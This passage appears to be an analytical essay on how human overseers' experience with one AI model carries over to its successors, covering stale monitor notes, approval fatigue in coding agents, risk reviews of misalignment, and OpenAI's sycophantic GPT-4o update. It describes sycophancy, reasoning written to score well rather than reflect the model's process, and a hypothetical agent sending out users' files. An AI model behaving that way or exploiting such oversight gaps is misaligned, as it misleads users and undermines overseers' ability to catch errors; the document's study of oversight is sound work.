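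These findings apply directly to AI monitors, models that check the work of other models, if they keep notes from one session to the next. Suppose a monitor has noted that the old version always handles dates correctly. After an update, the note could stop it from checking the dates. In the study, out-of-date experience lowered agents' success rate by 53 percentage points when the full record of the earlier task was in the conversation, by 27 when the agent had written notes in a memory file, and by 20 when the agent received only the most relevant entries. Marking the memory file with the version it described reduced the 27-point drop only to 20. The agents were operating tools rather than judging another model's outputs, so the drop for a monitor could be quite different.

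The study offers only an analogy to human behavior. Xu and colleagues note a resemblance to the Einstellung effect, in which people who have solved problems one way keep using that method even when a simpler one is available, but they don't claim the cause is the same.

### From wrong actions to wrong judgments

An experienced operator can make an error of action, reaching for the wrong key although she knows what she wants to do, or an error of judgment, deciding to trust something she shouldn't. Besnard and Cacitti's students, the untrimmed 777 and the mistaken transfer of steering on the McCain are mostly evidence about errors of action.

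An overseer who reads written reports has few chances to make errors of action. She might press the wrong button if an update swapped "accept" and "reject", but a developer can avoid that by keeping the buttons where they are. Someone who has to stop an AI agent within seconds faces a risk closer to the pilot's. Most overseers are more at risk from errors of judgment, which can also be harder to notice. An operator sees her mistake at once when a machine moves the wrong way, but a wrong report looks the same after an overseer accepts it.

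The Asiana crash also involved a judgment of this kind. Bramble explained that the pilots' belief in the autothrottle influenced where they directed their attention. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed, and the captain took at least 24, although the speed was on the displays in front of them. An overseer who expects a successor to get dates right may likewise overlook a wrong one. Similarly, in an experiment by Bilalić and colleagues (2008), which Xu and colleagues cite, expert chess players who knew a familiar solution kept attending to it while they reported looking for a better one.

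The assembly-line game is a purer example of misplaced trust. Before the update, someone who knew exactly when Marvin failed would have earned 3.2 cents a round, and someone who accepted every recommendation would have earned nothing. After the worst kind of incompatible update, someone relying on the old knowledge would earn only 0.2 cents a round, while someone who knew nothing and accepted everything would earn 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1.0 cent. The carry-over score would be (0.2 − 1.0) ÷ (3.2 − 0), or −0.25. These figures are calculated from the game's payoffs, not measured in a group of newcomers, but they show that old knowledge can be worse than none even when people make no mistakes in carrying out their choices.

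Old experience is worse than none only after an unusually unfavourable update. In all the language-model updates tabulated earlier, a list of the old version's weak spots still predicted the successor's errors better than chance. An overseer who uses such a list should therefore find more errors than a newcomer who makes the same number of checks at random.

The overseer could still do worse than a newcomer who checks more cases. In the earlier example, the successor makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases, and 110 of them are among the 200 cases on her list. This comparison assumes that anyone who checks a wrong case has an 80% chance of catching the error.

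| Who checks | Cases checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced overseer, using the old list | 200 | 62 |
| Newcomer, choosing at random | 200 | 126 |
| Newcomer, checking everything | 1,000 | 30 |

The experienced overseer knows more about where the errors are, but she lets twice as many through as the newcomer who checks everything. Whether her experience counts as harmful depends on which newcomer would have replaced her. She is the better choice if her employer gives everyone time for only 200 checks, but the worse one if newcomers must check every case while experienced staff may skip the ones they trust.

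Spot checks can help her find out whether the old list is still useful. If she also checked 200 of the 800 cases she trusts, she would encounter about 10 errors and catch 8. If all 150 errors had moved into those 800 cases, she would encounter about 38 and catch 30, which would give her good reason to stop using the list.

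## Whether the answer differs for more capable language models and agents

The comparison between the experienced overseer and the newcomer assumed that anyone who checks a wrong case has an 80% chance of catching the error, whichever version made it. That assumption may not hold when the successor is much more capable. Its remaining errors may be harder to see, and it may do things its predecessor couldn't, which nobody has learned to look for.

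If a model makes e errors and the overseer catches a share c of them, then:

errors that get through = e × (1 − c)

Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 cases. The old model makes 50 errors and she catches 80% of them, so 10 get through. The successor makes only 20. If she still catches 80%, 4 get through, but if the errors are so plausible that she catches only 40%, 12 do. Fewer errors get through than before only if she catches more than half of the successor's. At the 40% rate, she also has fewer examples to learn from. She catches 8 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 40, so she needs five times as many cases to collect the same number.

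### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Some evidence suggests that errors became harder to see in the early years of language models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM models. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a conference schedule. The researchers gave the models each task in 15 phrasings and sorted the answers into correct, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, admissions of ignorance, and text that didn't address the question.

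The early models were often avoidant. Developers then made models larger and trained them to follow instructions, and avoidance almost disappeared by GPT-4. Many of the avoidant answers became correct ones, but many others became wrong answers that looked sensible. Zhou and colleagues measured this as the share of failures that are wrong answers:

wrong ÷ (avoidant + wrong)

In an invented example, an old model gets 300 of 1,000 questions right, avoids 500 and gets 200 wrong. Its successor gets 600 right, avoids 50 and gets 350 wrong. Accuracy has doubled, but the share of failures that are wrong answers has risen from 29% to 88%. An overseer can easily see when a model has avoided a question, but she now has 350 wrong answers to find instead of 200. If she had learned that the old model usually went off the subject when it didn't know something, she has also lost her best warning sign.

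The researchers also asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct, with "unsure" as an option. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers was low enough to be safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little knowledge. People could tell which questions were hard but still often accepted wrong answers to them.

One general lesson did carry over. Nearly all the models made more errors on questions that people find harder, so an overseer would have been right to keep giving those questions more attention, but she still needed to check the easy ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5, mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy tasks, although it was almost perfect on easy science questions. The paper's introduction gives an example of how this can mislead users. Early models were so bad at addition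 that nobody relied on them for it. Later ones could add 50-digit numbers, so people began to use them as calculators, and then a model would fail at something like 3913 + 92.

Most of the people who judged the answers were not experts, and none of them had trained on one model before moving to the next, so the study doesn't measure how much expertise carries over. It also left out models that use tools or work through a problem at length before answering, as the leading models now do. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are anecdotes, so they can't show how common the failures were or whether people would have caught them.

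These results describe past models, and the trend in them may not continue. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5 before falling again with GPT-4, and developers can train a model to abstain more. For an overseer, the meaning of a confident answer or a refusal depends on how the developer trained that version.

The same caution applies to the reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer. Reading it can reveal an error even in an unfamiliar version, as with the Gemini grades that contradicted the model's own sound reasoning. But if a developer grades the reasoning during training, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects how the model reached the answer. Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report. An overseer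 who has learned that hesitant reasoning usually comes before a wrong answer should therefore retest that sign on a successor. She could take cases that each version gets wrong and compare how often the reasoning reveals the error.

### Whether users of a new model keep their old habits

An overseer who knows she has a more capable model might drop her old habits and start exploring again. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked for this in the records of a public website that offered free conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The site began with GPT-3.5 and had fully added GPT-4 by October 2023. The two models had separate entrances but the same interface, so users who switched models did so deliberately.

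The researchers studied how people asked, not what they asked for. They separated each opening request into the task itself and the wording around it, such as "please" or "I need". They then converted the wording into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured the distance between two sessions:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 if the wording is identical. By this measure, people formed habits quickly, settling on an average of two to four kinds of wording within about five sessions, though they kept bringing new tasks. Someone who used a word such as "help" or "should" in the first five sessions was 6 to 49 times as likely to use it in a later session as someone who hadn't, depending on the word. Part of that is personal style, but early use still predicted later use after the researchers allowed for differences between users.

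Zhu and colleagues studied 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They compared up to five of each person's last GPT-3.5 sessions with one another, and then with the person's first GPT-4 sessions. The distances among the last GPT-3.5 sessions clustered near zero. The distances between those sessions and the first GPT-4 sessions centred between 0.1 and 0.2, about the same as at the start of a typical user's explorations. The researchers conclude that a new model can restart exploration, even in people whose habits had become fixed.

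The comparison shows that the wording changed, but not whether it became more varied, because replacing one fixed phrase with another would produce the same result. People may also have saved different kinds of work for GPT-4, and the same study found that they word requests somewhat differently for different tasks. Those who switched were volunteers, and probably more curious than most.

The study also doesn't measure accuracy. The records don't include users' reactions or any judgment of whether an answer was right, so we can't tell whether the new wording got better answers. The bigger gap for an overseer is that a change in how users word requests doesn't establish a change in how they check answers. A user can rephrase every request and still accept the same kinds of answer without reading them closely.

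People who haven't chosen to switch models may find the change harder. Zhu and colleagues mention the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, when OpenAI abruptly withdrew an older model, GPT-4o. Many users complained, some because their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. These people noticed that their expertise was out of date because they could judge for themselves that the answers had got worse.

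### Trust in a coding agent while its models change

Checking is easier to study in coding agents, because the software records when a user approves an action or interrupts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the figures behind the pattern described earlier, in which experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

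Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. A new user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. That would be expertise, and it might well carry over to a new model, since knowing when to step in depends partly on knowing the work.

But users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupted to add context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks,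 which need more human input whoever is supervising.

The rise in automatic approval may also reflect fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some experienced users may have turned off a check they had already stopped doing properly, and others may simply have changed a default setting they never liked.

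Anthropic released new models during the period but reports these figures by user experience, not model version. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time must have averaged about five a day and probably worked with more than one model. Users therefore probably developed some of the trust behind the 40% figure with one version and kept it when they moved to the next.

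Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, because if they were, each release would have produced a jump. There was also no visible dip, which might have appeared if users had gone back to short, supervised steps with every new model. This is only thin evidence that users didn't become cautious again after each release, because it concerns one turn in a thousand, the seven-day averages would blur a brief change, and a stronger model's ability to work for longer could hide a few days of caution.

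Greater trust may have been justified, because among Anthropic's staff the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the count could miss errors it shares with the agent. Software is also unusually easy to check, because a programmer can run it. Anthropic expects that people may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

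To find out whether trust carries over too easily, researchers would need to follow the same users through a release. They could compare approvals and interruptions on tasks of similar difficulty in the weeks before and after, and count the errors that got through. Anthropic already has most of these records but lacks an independent count of errors.

### Reassurance that depends on what a model cannot do

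Some of an overseer's knowledge is about what the system cannot do. If a coding agent cannot reach the internet, a programmer has no reason to check whether it has sent her files to anyone, and she may correctly assume for years that it hasn't. Once a successor can reach the internet, those years are no evidence that it won't send her files, because the old version never had the chance to.

In the earlier calculation, an overseer who knew about an update did well to give her old record a tenth of its weight, but she should give it no weight when judging the risk of an action that the old version couldn't take. New experience may also come too slowly to help her. Suppose the successor takes some harmful action in one task out of 1,000, and she reviews one task each working day. On average she would need about four years to see it, and few language models stay available that long.

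Negative flips don't capture this problem, because they include only cases that the old version got right. A successor could get all of those cases right and still cause harm with an ability its predecessor lacked.

The same weakness affects judgments about whole models. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models, including harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give as their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or the training meant to align them. They found the report "far from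 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A judgment of this kind has an expiry date. If a successor is more capable and nothing else changes, the main reason for calling the risk low becomes weaker, even if no earlier model ever did any harm. Had the reviewers relied mostly on safeguards, their judgment could have lasted for as long as the safeguards worked on the new model. (The review was a fairly light one, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact it but removed nothing.)

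Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that experience with older models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A developer that has watched several generations of its own models therefore has the same problem as a nurse with a new version of the sepsis alarm, but the stakes are far higher.

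Developers can decide in advance when a judgment about one model will stop applying to later ones. Anthropic tried something like this in 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also covered future models within a specified scope. This is more careful than assuming that the next model will resemble the last, but it works only if someone can tell when a model is outside that scope.

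Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Anthropic's best task-based tests of these abilities have saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to tell them apart, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for models that could automate such research. If METR is right, even people whose job is to notice when an earlier reassurance stops holding can be unsure whether it has.

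### Old knowledge as a baseline

Large gains in capability make an overseer's knowledge of the old model a worse guide to where the successor will fail. But the overseer can also use that knowledge as a baseline, to notice that the successor is different. A newcomer can't tell that the successor agrees with users more often, because he doesn't know how often the old model did.

The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version.

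OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the GPT-4o update passed its checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and people in a small trial comparing the two versions in ordinary use seemed to like the new one. OpenAI also has experienced staff try every new model before release to get a feel for how it behaves. These testers knew how the company wanted its models to act, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. Some reported that the new model "felt" slightly off.

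None of the testers named sycophancy as the problem. They weren't explicitly testing for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between a vague objection from a few experts and positive results from everything it could measure. It released the update, and later called that "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers' impressions.

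Because they knew the old model, the testers noticed a change before release that the tests had missed. Ordinary users were less reliable judges, at least in the small trial. People like using a model that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one cause of the problem. An overseer who didn't know the old model well could easily have trusted the new one more.

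One success doesn't show how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless, and people who know a model well may dislike almost any change to its tone. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers object to 80% of the harmful ones and 40% of the others. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 harmful and 36 harmless ones, so only 18% of the updates they objected to would be harmful. That is still almost twice the 10% rate among all updates, which is enough to justify a few more days of testing but perhaps not to cancel a release. If the testers objected to only 10% of harmless updates, almost half of the updates they objected to would be harmful.

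More testing would have helped OpenAI only if it had known what to test for. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. A tester who could describe the problem as "it agrees with me when I'm wrong" would have pointed to a test that takes an afternoon to write. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to block releases based on testers' judgment, even when the measurements look good. It also says it will now announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effects to be subtle.

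An overseer can make her impressions more precise by writing down what she expects. Before working with a successor, she could choose 30 routine requests and predict how the old version would respond to each (e.g. answer, refuse, ask a question or go along with a false premise). Suppose 27 of her predictions are right for the old version but only 18 are right for the successor. Such a drop would almost never happen by chance, so she can be confident that the model's behaviour has changed. She can then examine the 12 mismatches, which are more useful than a general sense that something is different.

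Looking for changes between versions is particularly useful with capable models, because the overseer only has to know what the old version would have done. Finding errors requires her to know the right answer or be able to work it out, which gets harder as the model's work gets more advanced.

She would still have to look for it, because people can easily miss a switch, as they did in the face-recognition experiment. Her predictions would also be more useful if she could check them against the old version, but once the developer has shut it down, she can do that only if somebody has kept its answers. Many of the mismatches could be improvements rather than faults, and if she can't judge the answers herself, she needs someone who can.

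The 30 requests also come from work that the old version could do. A successor might handle all of them as before and behave badly only on jobs that her employer would never have given its predecessor, such as an afternoon of unsupervised changes to a live database. She should test the successor on those jobs too, but she has no baseline for them and can predict its behavior little better than a newcomer can.
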